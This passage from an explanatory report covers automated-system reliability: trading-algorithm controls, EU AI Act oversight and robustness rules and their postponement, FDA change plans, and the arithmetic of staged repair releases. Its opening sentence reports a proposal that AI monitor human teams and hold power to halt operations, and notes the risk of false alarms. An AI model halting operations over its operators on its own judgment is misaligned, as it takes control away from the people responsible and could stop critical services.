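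More controversially, he suggests that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. This could have helped the Patriot crews, but a false alarm could also stop a hospital or an air defence battery when people needed it most.

The research covers organisations chosen for their good records. Without a matching study of organisations with bad records, it is hard to know which habits prevented accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems whatever their managers do, and Hawley applies that view to Patriot. Hawley also reports that some high-reliability units had to build their own cultures, which put them at odds with the wider organisation.

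### What the law requires

Trading has the most detailed rules. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. The SEC first enforced the rule in its case against Knight Capital.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers the controlled deployment of trading algorithms, stress tests, yearly reviews and a "kill functionality" for cancelling orders in an emergency. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes the controls applied before an order goes out, including limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages. Firms also need a throttle on repeated executions to guard against the kind of fault that ruined Knight.

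The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, added guidance after a flash crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a learned component or replace a data feed. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Firms should also be able to suspend a purchased algorithm without the supplier's consent. Because retesting follows changes the firm makes, a change in the market might not prompt a new test before the yearly review.

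The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to faults in the system or its environment, which builders may achieve with backup plans. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people override or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. In some cases of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

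Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the robustness provisions. The wording leaves open how resilient a system has to be. Under the oversight article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness alone seems a weak protection if motivated people cannot keep watching for more than half an hour.

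None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses that the act lists, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

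Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities. This rule works for faults introduced by a new version. But a hiring model that stays the same while the labour market changes would remain exempt, even though its error rate might have risen more than that of an updated model.

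Requiring approval for every change to a medical device can discourage repairs. Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and what could go wrong. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan can cover retraining on new data, but not a repair that nobody foresaw.

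### Delay in repairing known faults

Staged release delays repairs as well as faults. Suppose the service with a million users has a known fault that causes 1,000 wrong decisions a day. The repair reaches 1 per cent of users on the first day, 10 per cent on the second, half on the third and everyone on the fourth. This results in about 2,390 more wrong decisions than an immediate release would.

If the repair introduces a fault like the one in the earlier example and staff catch it after a day, staging prevents 19,800 wrong decisions. The break-even point depends on how much harm the known fault is doing.

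| Wrong decisions per day from the known fault | Staging is worthwhile if the chance of a new fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | Never worthwhile |

The same figures apply to an improvement that would prevent that many errors a day, so releasing a better model slowly allows errors it would have prevented, even when nothing is broken. Operators can reasonably stage routine updates and send urgent repairs to everyone at once. But engineers usually have the least time to test urgent repairs, which makes new faults more likely.
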